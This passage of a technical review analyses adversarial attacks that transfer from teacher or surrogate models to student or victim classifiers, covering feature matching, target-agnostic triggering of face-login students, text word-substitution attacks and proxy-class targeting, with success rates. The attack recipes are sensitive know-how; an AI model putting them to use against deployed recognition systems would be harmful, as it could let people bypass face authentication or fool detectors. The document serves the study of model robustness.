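The budgets differed too, because the researchers chose them by eye so that people would not notice the changes. For traffic signs, the paper gives a budget of 0.01 with the main results and 0.005 with the tests of different layers, yet it reports identical success rates for both. One of the two budgets is presumably a mistake. With either one, the DSSIM budget for signs was at least as large as the budget for irises, but the attack on signs succeeded less than half as often.

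The budgets rank differently when measured by the straight-line distance between pixel values, at 7.77 for signs, 8.17 for faces, 9.04 for irises and 13.52 for flowers. The sign images changed least by this measure, which may partly explain their lower success rate. The flower images changed most, so a small budget is unlikely to explain why that attack failed.

The comparison covers only four students, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor. It does show that an attack can succeed when the teacher and student tasks are not similar.

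### Attacking different layers of the same student

Wang and colleagues also attacked each student at different layers. These tests are better controlled because the student, its task, classes and budget stay the same.

For the face student, attacks on layers 13 to 15 succeeded more than 88 percent of the time, and layer 15, the last frozen layer, worked best. At layer 10 and earlier, the success rate dropped to 1.2 percent. For the iris student, the rate dropped from about 96 percent to below 40 percent. To match two faces at an early layer, an attacker would have to match their lines and edges, which would visibly change the picture.

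Attacks on the traffic sign student worked best when they targeted layer 10, the last layer it had kept unchanged from the teacher. The success rate was lower at earlier layers, as it was for faces and irises, but it was also lower at later layers. Training had changed those later layers, so the attacker was matching teacher features that the student no longer computed. The flower student had changed every layer, and the success rate was low whichever layer the attacker targeted. One of the defences that Wang and colleagues propose exploits the same weakness by pushing a student's features away from its teacher's.

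The results for layer 10 allow a rough comparison between tasks, since all three of these students had 16 layers. The targeted success rate was 43.7 percent for signs, below 40 percent for irises and 1.2 percent for faces. The face student, whose task was closest to its teacher's, was by far the hardest to attack at that depth. However, the attack on it also had the smallest budget, and only the sign student had retrained its later layers. The results are therefore weak evidence that similar tasks make attacks harder, and they don't support the idea that similar tasks make attacks easier.

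In these tests, Wang and colleagues changed the layer the attacker chose but kept the number of layers the developer froze the same. The results suggest that a face student with only ten frozen layers would have been much harder to attack, but the researchers did not build one for this test.

The error rate can be misleading. The iris student's error rate under the untargeted attack stayed near 100 percent at every layer, even where the targeted attack mostly failed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the student's high sensitivity to noise of any kind. When they deleted a random 2 percent of the pixels in ordinary test images, its accuracy fell from 88 to 52 percent.

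### Attacking the teacher's output layer

In all four tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, fewer than 0.3 percent of the images altered to fool the teacher also fooled the student, even though the student reused many of the teacher's layers. For this test, they replaced feature matching with an output-layer attack by Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model give a wrong answer. They could run it only in untargeted form because the teacher had no scores for the student's classes.

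Wang and colleagues attribute this to the differences between the tasks, which give the student a new output layer with its own boundaries between classes. The size of the changes to the images may matter just as much. The iris student fails on slightly noisy images, so the adversarial images that barely affected it had probably been changed very little. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses one of the teacher's boundaries may not move the features far enough to cross one of the student's.

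A later experiment supports this second explanation. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) also attacked a teacher's output layer, but they used a fixed budget of 8/255 per pixel instead of looking for the smallest change. Their attacker knows the teacher but knows nothing about the student's data or labels, not even how many classes it has. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the original image through the ImageNet teacher and rank the teacher's classes by score.
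2. Choose a class at a fixed position in that ranking, below the top one.
3. Alter the image step by step to raise the teacher's score for that class.

The original image doesn't need to belong to any ImageNet class, because the attack uses the teacher's labels only to find a direction that moves the image's features toward those of a different group of images.

The student kept the teacher's layers frozen and had a new output layer for CIFAR-10. The attack raised its error rate from 22.10 to 66.19 percent. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38 percent, so noise alone could produce about half of the increase. The paper describes the shared teacher as ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in another, so the attacker's layers may not have been exactly the same as the student's.

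This attack is targeted on the teacher and untargeted on the student. Abdelkader and colleagues counted only the student's errors, and an attacker who pushes an image toward one of the teacher's classes cannot tell which class the student will assign it to. They found that aiming at classes the teacher already considered likely caused more errors than aiming at unlikely ones. Features that are easy to change in the teacher therefore seem easy to change in the student too, even though the two models sort images into different classes.

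### Triggering a class that the attacker did not choose

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that needs neither the student's labels nor a picture of the target. It could help someone get past a face login when being mistaken for any registered user is enough.

The attacker designs an image that makes one of the teacher's final features extremely large and keeps all the others at zero or below. Suppose feature i has the value a, and the student's output layer gives it the weight W₁ᵢ for class 1 and W₂ᵢ for class 2. Leaving out constants, class 1 leads class 2 by

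(W₁ᵢ − W₂ᵢ) · a.

The student turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, so the ratio between the two probabilities is e raised to the power of this lead. With invented weights of 0.05 and 0.03 and an ordinary feature value of 24, the lead is 0.48, and class 1 is only about 1.6 times as probable as class 2. If the attacker raises the feature to 1,000, the lead is 20 and class 1 becomes almost 500 million times as probable. One class nearly always has the largest weight for the feature, so the attack will make the student very confident in that class.

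Rezaei and Liu tested the attack on students that kept VGG-Face frozen and learned to recognise between 5 and 20 people. They counted an image as a success if the student assigned it to any of those people with at least 99 percent confidence.

| People the student recognises | Images that triggered someone | Average attempts needed to trigger everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.8% | 48 |
| 10 | 83.1% | 150 |
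| 15 | 82.1% | 323 |
| 20 | 79.2% | 413 |

Ordinary photographs of strangers triggered someone 12.6 percent of the time, which is the baseline for the first of these results.

The attack is targeted only in the sense that the attacker chooses a feature and aims for a confident answer. The student's weights, which the attacker can't see, determine which person the student names. To trigger a particular person with Rezaei and Liu's method, an attacker has to try features on the student one by one. If all 20 people were equally easy to trigger, triggering all of them would take roughly 90 attempts at this success rate. It took 413, so some people must have been much harder to trigger than others.

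The attack also has no perturbation budget. Rezaei and Liu usually started from a blank image, and the result doesn't have to look like a face. In ordinary photographs, the largest feature averaged about 24 and never exceeded 47.22. When the researchers capped the features of the crafted images at 50, the success rate fell to almost zero. The attack therefore depends on inputs far outside what the student would normally receive, and a developer could detect them by checking for unusually large features.

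Retraining more of the teacher's layers made the attack less effective but did not stop it, as in the comparison of the four image students. A separate speech experiment hints at the effect of label overlap. The teacher had learned to recognise the ten spoken digits, and the students learned spoken commands from a dataset that also included the digits. As the number of classes grew from 10 to 15, the attempts needed to trigger every class rose from 114 to 812. Rezaei and Liu think the student had more connections for the digits, which made the other words harder to trigger. When they trained students on six commands that the teacher had never learned, and no digits, about 17 attempts were enough. New classes may therefore be hard to trigger only when the student also has classes the teacher had learned, although the experiment also changed the number of classes.

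### Text classifiers with 6 and 20 classes

Attacks on text are different because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) used GloVe as the teacher. GloVe is a published model that represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The students started from these lists and learned to classify news articles, film reviews and online newsgroup messages.

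The attacker sends the student 1,000 single words and records the probability the student gives each class for each word. The attacker then uses these probabilities to train a small model that estimates how strongly any other word points to each class. To alter a message, the attacker replaces words that point to its true class with near neighbours in GloVe that point to the target class and are the same part of speech. Unlike in the image attacks, the attacker here learns directly about the student's task.

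Pal and Tople sorted the same newsgroup data into 6 broad classes and into 20 narrow ones. They tried to make the student assign messages about politics to each of the other classes. They report average success rates of 75 percent with 6 classes and 41 percent with 20, but the attacker could choose from 300 replacements for each word in the first case and only 200 in the second. Averaging their results for the individual targets gives a fairer comparison.

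| Candidate replacements per word | 6 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 24% |
| 200 | 68% | 41% |
| 300 | 75% | |

Success still fell sharply with more classes. But random answers would have hit the target about 17 percent of the time with 6 classes and only 5 percent with 20. The attack's success rate was four times that baseline with 6 classes and eight times with 20. The two cases also differed in other ways. With 6 classes, the attack replaced between 9 and 37 percent of the words on average, depending on the target. With 20, it never averaged more than 6 percent, because it ran out of suitable replacements. The student with 20 classes was also much less accurate on unaltered messages, at 67.3 percent compared with 92.1 percent.

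The choice of target class mattered more than the number of classes. With 6 classes and 200 candidates, the attack got every political message classified as recreation, but it succeeded only 1 percent of the time when the target was computers. With 20 classes, it succeeded 90 percent of the time when the target was the group on Christianity and 4 percent when it was the group on atheism. Pal and Tople explain that a class is easier to reach if it shares vocabulary with the original message. This similarity is between two of the student's own classes, so it can vary greatly while the teacher and both tasks stay the same.

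Retraining the teacher's part of the student made the attack more successful, the opposite of its effect in images. In a test that sorted news into real and fake, the attacker could choose from 20 replacements per word and change up to a fifth of the text. The student classified 75.3 percent of real articles as fake and 54.1 percent of fake ones as real when GloVe was frozen, compared with 89.3 and 70.5 percent when it had retrained the GloVe word vectors. The retrained student may have relied more on individual words, since word scores alone classified 97.4 percent of articles correctly for it and 85.8 percent for the frozen one. The attack also didn't depend on the teacher's features staying the same, because the attacker had queried the student. These rates aren't comparable with those for the newsgroups, because with only two classes every error counts as a targeted success.

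Pal and Tople also tried something closer to feature matching, with BERT as the teacher. They added sentences from a real news article to fake articles, which moved the fake articles' features in the original BERT closer to the real one's. The student then labelled 39 percent of the fake articles as real. Its training had updated every layer, but in such small steps that its features probably stayed close to the teacher's.

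### Many students of the same teachers

The early comparisons changed the teacher or its design along with the student's task. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in a much larger study, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained students for four tasks from each of 21 teachers, for a total of 352 students. They either froze the teacher or retrained everything, and they added one or three new layers at the end. The teachers had learned from images without labels, for example by restoring the colours of grey photographs, so they had no classes for an attacker to target.

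The researchers made adversarial examples on one student and tried them on another student of the same teacher, in about 20,000 combinations, to find which differences between the students weakened the attack most. The attack weakened most when the teacher's weights were frozen in one student and retrained in the other. Differences in the students' datasets, and so in their tasks, had a separate, second-largest effect, and differences in the number of new layers mattered least. Students with frozen teacher weights were easy to attack, while fully retrained students were much harder, almost regardless of what else the attacker knew.

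The average error rates under attack also differed between the four tasks:

| Student's data | Error rate, averaged over the 21 teachers |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs) | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small photographs) | 63% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 47% |
| Oxford Flowers (102 kinds of flower) | 29% |

Nearly all the teachers were trained on ImageNet, which includes many dog breeds, so the pet students' task was probably the closest to their teachers' data. Yet the pet students made fewer errors than the students of either CIFAR dataset. The low resolution of the CIFAR images may again be part of the reason, as in Nern and colleagues' measurements of how far features move.

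Arakelyan and colleagues count every wrong answer, including mistakes the student would have made without an attack, so these figures don't measure the effect of the attacks alone. With some teachers trained to restore colours, the error rates were about 99 percent on CIFAR-100 and 89 percent on CIFAR-10, roughly what random guessing would give. The researchers also ran targeted attacks and report similar patterns, but they count any misclassification as successful transfer, so their results can't show how often the student chose the attacker's class.

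They also tested a simpler attack that uses only the teacher and pushes an image's features as far as possible from their original values. It worked better than almost all the attacks made using other students. In a further test with one teacher, attackers who had the teacher's weights did at least as well on average as attackers who lacked the weights but knew the student's dataset and how the student was trained.

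The same kind of attack also works across tasks that differ in more than their classes. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, built two students on one frozen teacher, one to classify images and one to outline each object. An attack made for one student did little to the other, but an untargeted attack on the teacher's features disrupted both.

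## Controlled experiments on label overlap

In most comparisons of students, the number of frozen layers, the perturbation budget or the network design changed along with the task. Two studies by one group, published in 2020 and 2021, kept more of these fixed and varied which classes the attacker's surrogate model had. Both used separately trained surrogates and victims, so the results show how much shared labels help an attacker who doesn't have the victim's weights.

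### The feature-distribution attack

A feature-matching attack makes an image resemble one target image. This works well if the attacker has the victim's own layers, but two separately trained models may respond to different details of that image. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, note that an earlier attack of this kind rarely succeeded on ImageNet and depended on a carefully selected target image. They proposed aiming at the features of the whole target class instead. Their feature-distribution attack has three steps:

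1. The attacker picks a layer of the surrogate and runs many labelled images through it to collect their features.
2. The attacker trains a small extra classifier to judge whether a set of features came from an image of the target class. The surrogate's own weights do not change.
3. The attacker alters the starting image step by step to make the small classifier as sure as possible that it belongs to the target class.

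Let f(x) stand for the features of image x at the chosen layer and t for the target class. Within the perturbation budget, the attack looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

p(t | f(x′)) + η · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ / ‖f(x)‖₂.

The first term is the small classifier's probability for the target class. The second term grows as the features move away from their original values, and η is a small weight. In a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet50 surrogate and a DenseNet121 victim, adding the second term raised the targeted success rate from 12.6 to 24.3 percent.

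The attack transferred best from layers in the middle of the network. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that earlier layers don't yet represent classes clearly, while later ones are specialized to one network. The best layer was roughly the same for every victim model they attacked, so an attacker can find it by testing on their own models.

Later in 2020, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues extended the attack to as many as five layers at once in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*. They also added a term that raises the target class's score at the surrogate's output layer. Without it, the inner features of both models could look almost exactly like the target class while the last few layers still predicted a different class. Between the same two network designs, the transfer success rate rose from 19.4 percent with one layer to 57.9 percent with five layers and the output term.

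### The output-layer attack used for comparison

Both label studies compare the feature-distribution attack with an output-layer attack, which raises the surrogate's probability for the target class and carries part of each step's direction into the next. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 16/255 and ran for ten steps. Between models with identical ImageNet classes, the feature-distribution attack reached the target class 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for the output-layer attack.

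Ten steps are too few for a fair comparison, because targeted attacks can keep improving for hundreds of steps, as *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) showed. Earlier work had identified a weakness in the usual objective, −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the target. The gradient of this objective with respect to the target's score is p − 1. Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99 percent, the gradient is only a hundredth of its maximum size, although a separate victim model may still not predict the target. *On Success and Simplicity* instead maximized the score itself, which keeps this gradient constant.

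With this change and random resizing of the image at each step, Zhao and colleagues reached 29.3 percent after 20 steps and 72.5 percent after 300, again from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. On images that started as random noise and had no perturbation budget, their attack succeeded 84.1 percent of the time and the feature-distribution attack 65.8 percent. Output-layer attacks have improved since then. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) raised the average rate of Zhao and colleagues' method from 25.8 to 36.1 percent in a test it describes as worst-case, with a ResNet50 surrogate.

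The large gap between the two attacks in the label studies is therefore partly due to a weak output-layer attack. However, these later comparisons used surrogates and victims with the same classes, so they don't show whether a longer output-layer attack would also catch up when the labels differ.

### Ten shared labels and no shared images

For their 2020 experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues built two datasets, A and B, each with 15 broad classes made by merging ImageNet classes. Ten labels appear in both: fish, bird, lizard, snake, spider, dog, cat, insect, boat, and car or truck. Each shared label covers different images in the two datasets. The birds in A are bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while those in B are house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. Each dataset also has five labels of its own, such as turtles in A and computers in B.

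The researchers trained a ResNet50 surrogate and a DenseNet121 victim on each set. When they attacked one 15-class model with another, they used only images from the ten shared classes and targeted each of the other nine shared classes for every image. They also tested models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the targeted success rate for the output-layer attack and for the best version of the feature-distribution attack.

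| Victim's classes | Surrogate's classes | Output-layer attack | Feature-distribution attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (set B) | The same 15 | 21.4% | 78.5% |
| 15 (set B) | 15 (set A) | 11.7% | 63.1% |
| 15 (set B) | All 1,000 | 3.3% | 45.5% |
| 15 (set A) | The same 15 | 19.2% | 77.8% |
| 15 (set A) | 15 (set B) | 11.4% | 56.2% |
| 15 (set A) | All 1,000 | 2.7% | 45.5% |
| All 1,000 | The same 1,000 | 3.0% | 57.9% |
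| All 1,000 | 15 (set A) | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| All 1,000 | 15 (set B) | 1.0% | 12.2% |

When the victim was trained on B, using a surrogate trained on A instead of B lowered the success rate from 78.5 to 63.1 percent. The attack still caused errors on 77 percent of images. If those errors had been spread evenly across the 14 wrong classes, only 5.5 percent of images would have been classified as the target, so the attacker kept most of their control over the answer. The output-layer attack lost 40 to 45 percent of its success when the surrogate and victim were trained on different sets, while the feature-distribution attack lost 20 to 28 percent.

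This drop reflects the different images used for the shared labels, and perhaps the five labels that differed. A missing label can't explain it, because both models had every class that the attacker used. The two models also learned the shared classes somewhat differently. The victim trained on B correctly classified 95.5 percent of B's test images from those classes, but only 87.9 percent of A's.

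The starting images also changed between the tests, because they came from the surrogate's dataset. An attack from A on the victim trained on B might start from a jay, a bird absent from B. The researchers used only images that both models classified correctly, but the victim may have classified the unfamiliar ones with less confidence. Those images would then be easier to push into another class, so training on different images could reduce transfer by more than the measured 15 points.

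### Models with 15 and 1,000 classes

When the surrogate had all 1,000 classes and the victim had 15, the attacker aimed at a random ImageNet class within the broader target, such as "robin" for "bird". This worked 45.5 percent of the time. In the reverse case, attacks from a surrogate trained on A's 15 classes made the 1,000-class victim predict a class within the target only 12.6 percent of the time.

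Attacks succeeded much more often from a detailed model to a coarse one than in the other direction, but the coarse victim was also more likely to choose the target by chance. A 15-class victim answering at random would choose it 6.7 percent of the time. A 1,000-class victim would do so about 0.5 percent of the time, because a hit meant choosing one of the ImageNet classes, usually five, that make up the broader target. The detailed-to-coarse success rate was about 7 times its chance baseline, and the coarse-to-detailed rate was about 25 times its own.

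The rule for counting hits was also stricter in the reverse case. ImageNet has well over 100 dog classes, five of which are in A. If an attack aimed at "dog" made the 1,000-class victim output "poodle", the researchers counted a failure, whereas a 15-class victim would have had only one dog class to output. The 12.6 percent therefore excludes images that the victim classified as the right general kind of thing but the wrong breed or species.

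Comparing different surrogates against one victim is safer. Against the victim trained on B, success was 33 points lower with the 1,000-class surrogate than with the surrogate trained on B. Against the 1,000-class victim, attacks from a surrogate with the same classes succeeded 57.9 percent of the time, even though only one exact class counted as success, while attacks from the surrogate trained on A succeeded 12.6 percent of the time with several classes accepted. In both cases, a mismatch in how finely the two models divide their classes lowered success more than training on entirely different images did.

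The surrogate trained on A did better against B's victim than the 1,000-class surrogate, at 63.1 percent compared with 45.5 percent, even though only the 1,000-class surrogate had trained on B's images, and it had trained on all of them. For a targeted attack, having the same labels at the same level of detail may therefore matter more than having the same images. Other differences may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers had tuned the attack for 15-class surrogates but not for this use of the 1,000-class one, B's images made up only about 7 percent of the larger model's training data, and the starting images and targets differed.

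Adding the output term to the five-layer attack raised success from 38.6 to 57.9 percent when both models had the same 1,000 classes. In attacks from A to B, it made almost no difference (61.9 and 63.1 percent). In attacks from the 1,000-class surrogate to B's victim, it lowered success from 45.5 to 36.3 percent. Inkawhich and colleagues think the class boundaries of these last two models differed too much for the surrogate's output layer to guide the attack well. The surrogate's inner features were useful in all three cases.

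They also trained a surrogate on a third set with 20 broader classes. It reached 24.3 percent against the 1,000-class victim, about twice the rate of the 15-class surrogates, and they attribute the improvement to the larger number of classes. But the third set also groups more closely related things together. Its dogs are all retrievers, while the dogs in A range from basset hounds to Staffordshire bull terriers, and a narrower class may be easier to imitate.

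### Choosing a proxy class

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues removed the shared labels entirely, so the attacker needed a proxy class for every target.

The experiments used a class correspondence matrix to record the victim's answers to ordinary images, with a row for each of the attacker's classes and a column for each of the victim's. As a hypothetical example, if the victim called 60 of 100 lizards snakes, the entry for lizard and snake would be 0.6. An attacker who wants the answer "snake" finds a large entry in the snake column and uses that row's class as the proxy. Either attack then runs as usual on the surrogate.

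The attacker needs to build the matrix only once, using unaltered, labelled images for their own classes and only the victim's top answer for each image. Victims with different network designs gave very similar matrices, so the pattern of matches seems to come mainly from the data. Most of the strong matches were also intuitive, so an attacker could guess many of them without sending the victim anything.

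An attacker could also work in the opposite direction, by running images of the student's classes through the teacher. *Cross-domain Cross-architecture Black-box Attacks on Fine-tuned Models with Transferred Evolutionary Strategies* (2022) reports a small example with an ImageNet model. For artistic pictures of alarm clocks, the model's top class was "analog clock", with a probability of 0.54. The match was much poorer for clip-art beds, for which the top class was "envelope", at 0.10. This method needs no queries to the student, but the paper did not test whether the matches were good enough for a targeted attack.

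### Two tests with different conceptual overlap

Inkawhich and colleagues made 30 broad classes, each from five ImageNet classes, and divided them between attacker and victim in two ways. The first test split related classes between the two. The attacker had house cats, small vehicles, lizards, hounds and spaniels, and the victim had big cats, large vehicles, snakes, terriers and retrievers. In the second test, the attacker had all four kinds of dog and the victim had all the cats and road vehicles, so their classes overlapped less in meaning.

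The attacker used two surrogates together, and each of the six victims had a different network design. The researchers chose which layers to attack using only models trained on the attacker's classes. They attacked the 11 most strongly matched pairs in the first test and the ten most strongly matched in the second, using about 3,300 starting images for each pair and victim. The table shows 14 of these 21 pairs, with rates averaged over the six victims.

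| Target (victim's class) | Proxy (attacker's class) | Test | Output-layer attack | Feature-distribution attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terriers or retrievers | Spaniels | First | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicles | Small vehicles | First | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Large vehicles | Boats | First | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Large vehicles | Trains | Second | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Large vehicles | Boats | Second | 3.0% | 6.3% |
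| Snakes | Lizards | First | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Big cats | House cats | First | 11.3% | 54.1% |
| House cats | Spaniels | Second | 5.1% | 22.5% |
| Beetles | Other insects | First | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetles | Spiders | First | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Spiders | Other insects | Second | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| Spiders | Beetles | Second | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Fungi | Crabs | Second | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Fungi | Fruit | Second | 2.2% | 5.6% |

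The rates for the best pairs are high for models with no labels in common. Inkawhich and colleagues compare them with the roughly 50 percent that the best attacks achieved between models with the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a victim with 15 broad classes is easier to attack. The 78 percent from the 2020 experiment is a better reference because both models had the same 15 classes. None of the 21 pairs reached that rate, even though the attacker now had two surrogates. The dog result was also easier to achieve than the others because either of two classes counted as a hit.

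Attacks succeeded less often in the second test, where the labels overlapped less in meaning. The published success rates average about 33 percent across the 11 pairs in the first test and 21 percent across the 10 in the second. Most of that difference comes from the best pairs. Four pairs exceeded 50 percent in the first test and none did in the second, while the medians were similar, at about 25 and 20 percent. The targets and the victims' training images also changed between the tests, so overlap in meaning may not account for the whole difference.

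### Why some strong matches failed

Comparisons between two proxies for the same target are better controlled. In the first test, the attacker switched from small vehicles to boats as a proxy for large vehicles, while the victims, target, budget and pool of starting images stayed the same. The success rate fell from 65.3 to 2.1 percent, even though the victims tended to classify ordinary boats as large vehicles. In the second test, boats failed again but trains worked. Other insects were also a much better proxy for beetles than spiders were.

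A possible explanation is that a forced choice is weak evidence that two classes share features. A victim without a boat class must still assign a boat to one of its classes, and "large vehicle" may only fit better than the others. When an attack adds boat-like features to a photograph of a monkey, the victim can still choose "monkey" or another class. Small and large vehicles both have wheels and windscreens and appear on roads, so features of one are more likely to count as evidence for the other. The experiments did not test this explanation.

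Some targets may be hard to reach with any proxy. Neither crabs nor fruit worked well for fungi, and musical instruments failed as a proxy for clothing in both tests, at 8.9 and 8.2 percent. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also found large differences between targets when it used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to attack classifiers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Among five targets, average success ranged from 40.5 percent for "road" to 93.6 percent for "bicycle". The paper attributes the differences to models recognising some classes by colour or other broad features that a small perturbation can't easily reproduce. This can't explain why boats failed as a proxy, since small vehicles reached the same target easily.

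The victim's design also made a large difference. With turtles as the proxy for crabs, attacks succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against a ResNet34 victim and 49.1 percent against a VGG19 victim, although both were trained on the same images and labels. For some pairs, the average over six victims therefore doesn't show whether a particular victim is at risk.

The differences between proxies also shrink when the attacker can query the victim during the attack. For eight of the pairs, Inkawhich and colleagues started with the feature-distribution attack and then adjusted the image according to the victim's responses. Success rates for these pairs ranged from 22 to 65 percent without queries and from 76 to 89 percent after 1,000 queries per image. With queries alone, starting from the original image, the rates were between 17 and 43 percent. The eight pairs did not include boats or any of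 the other clear failures.

### Is a strong match necessary?

Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match in the correspondence matrix is not sufficient for a targeted attack to succeed, as the boats show. They also suggest that a strong match is necessary for reliable success. In their example, birds are too weakly related to big game to work as a proxy for it.

The experiments can't confirm this second claim, because the researchers attacked only strong matches. To confirm it, they would also have to attack weak matches and find that these attacks nearly always fail. Six of the victim's 15 classes in the first test and eight in the second were never targets. Weak matches would plausibly do worse, but the boats are a reason for caution. If ordinary images can match strongly while the attack fails, the matrix is an imperfect measure of whatever the attack depends on, and it could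 miss some pairs that would work.

A useful test would take one target and try all 15 of the attacker's classes as proxies. This would show whether success rises steadily with how closely the proxy matches the target.

### The class of the starting image

These rates are all averages over many kinds of starting image, and success depends heavily on the kind. The feature-distribution attack succeeded on 84 percent of monkey images but only 32 percent of clothing images when lizards were the proxy for snakes. It succeeded on 51 percent of terrier images and 16 percent of fungus images when insects were the proxy for beetles. Labels, models and proxies were the same within each comparison.

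Zhao and colleagues found evidence that the attack works best on images that already resemble the target. They tested transfer between models with the same 1,000 classes, ranked the classes by how likely they were for the unaltered image, and aimed at different positions in the ranking. The attack succeeded 83.8 percent of the time when the target was the second most likely class and 52.8 percent when it was the least likely.

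However, the effect can be small. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests attacks aimed at a target image instead of a class. On all 12 models, the successful attacks started from images slightly more similar to the target than the failed ones did.

Similarity in meaning doesn't explain the beetle result. Terriers were the easiest images to turn into beetles, even though the victim models' classes also included butterflies and crabs, which are much closer to beetles. The best starting class also differed between the two targets. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to unforeseen interactions between the features of the original image and those of the target. An attacker who can choose the starting image can try several kinds and keep the one that works best.

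### From ImageNet to Places365

The largest experiment in the 2021 study used surrogates trained on ImageNet and victims trained on Places365, the dataset of scenes. The researchers ran ImageNet's validation images, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes, through a Places365 model to build the correspondence matrix. They selected 20 pairs from the strong matches. Eight pairs, including those for carousel and for shoe shop, had the same label in both datasets. In the other 12, the ImageNet proxy was usually closely related to the scene, such as a mountain tent for a campsite or a baseball player for a baseball field.

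The paper lists a success rate for each pair but no average for either group. Averaging its figures for the feature-distribution attack gives 43.7 percent for the eight pairs with shared labels and 26.4 percent for the other 12. Both are far above the roughly 0.3 percent expected from choosing among the 365 classes at random. For the output-layer attack, the averages were only 3.1 and 2.3 percent.

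| Pairs | Number | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label in both datasets | 8 | 43.7% | 31.4% | 20.9% (barn) | 80.8% (shoe shop) |
| Different labels | 12 | 26.4% | 20.8% | 6.6% (hot spring, from geyser) | 59.5% (campsite, from mountain tent) |

A shared label seems to help, but the two groups overlap a good deal. Half of the pairs with different labels did better than the barn, and three shared labels account for much of the higher mean. The 17-point gap between the means is much smaller than the 52-point gap between monkey and clothing starting images in the snake test.

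The division between the groups is partly arbitrary. "Lighthouse" and "beacon" count as different labels, as do "jail cell" and "prison", though the words in each pair mean nearly the same thing. Attacks succeeded only 12.7 percent of the time on the first pair and 19.5 percent on the second. Moving both pairs into the group with shared labels would narrow the gap between the groups' mean success rates from 17 percentage points to about 10. A shared label doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, and using different names for the same thing doesn't seem to be what makes attacks fail.

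The researchers picked all 20 pairs because the victim already treated their images alike, so none of these averages describes an attack on a typical class. They did not attack the other 345 classes in Places365. An attacker who needs one particular scene may find no good proxy for it among ImageNet's classes, and the success rate could then be much lower than 26 percent.

The studies also can't isolate the effect of labels, because the images changed whenever the labels did. Even where the two datasets share a label, ImageNet's images were collected to show objects and Places365's to show scenes. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a surrogate and a victim on the same photographs, grouped into different classes for each model. Richards and colleagues varied shared classes and shared training examples separately, but only with untargeted attacks.

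## Controlled experiments on shared data and shared pretraining

Nearly all the controlled experiments on shared training data and shared pretraining used untargeted attacks. Their error rates still put an upper limit on targeted success, because only misclassified images can end up in the wrong class the attacker chose. If an attack causes errors on 20 percent of images, at most 20 percent can have ended up in that class. A high error rate gives much less information about targeted success.

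Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a task has only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested three medical tasks, two of which have two classes. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, attacked detectors whose only outputs are "authentic" and "manipulated". The results on these two-class tasks therefore apply to targeted attacks too, though only to the easiest kind. Richards and colleagues and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* used tasks with more classes and counted any error as a successful attack.

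### Varying shared classes and shared images

Richards and colleagues studied an attacker who can't query the victim and has only one chance to attack it. They trained the surrogate and the victim from scratch, using the same architecture for both. Their datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of images 84 pixels wide.

To keep the size of the training sets constant as their overlap changed, the researchers always gave each model half of the classes and half of the images. On CIFAR-100, for example, both models had 50 classes whether they shared two of them or all 50. Within the shared classes, the proportion of images that both models trained on ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25. The researchers ran each of the 25 combinations of class and image overlap on CIFAR-100 five times, with new random draws each time.

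The attack took 1,000 small steps to increase the surrogate's error and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is common, that limit is almost five times the usual 16/255, and people would easily notice the changes. Richards and colleagues measured success as the drop in the victim's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

| Dataset | Classes per model | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared images |
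|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing classes helped the attacker on the two small tasks, and sharing images helped on the two larger ones. If the researchers calculated the other correlations from 25 averages, any of them between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Both class correlations for the 50-class models fall in that range, so the apparent reversal between CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet may be due to chance too.

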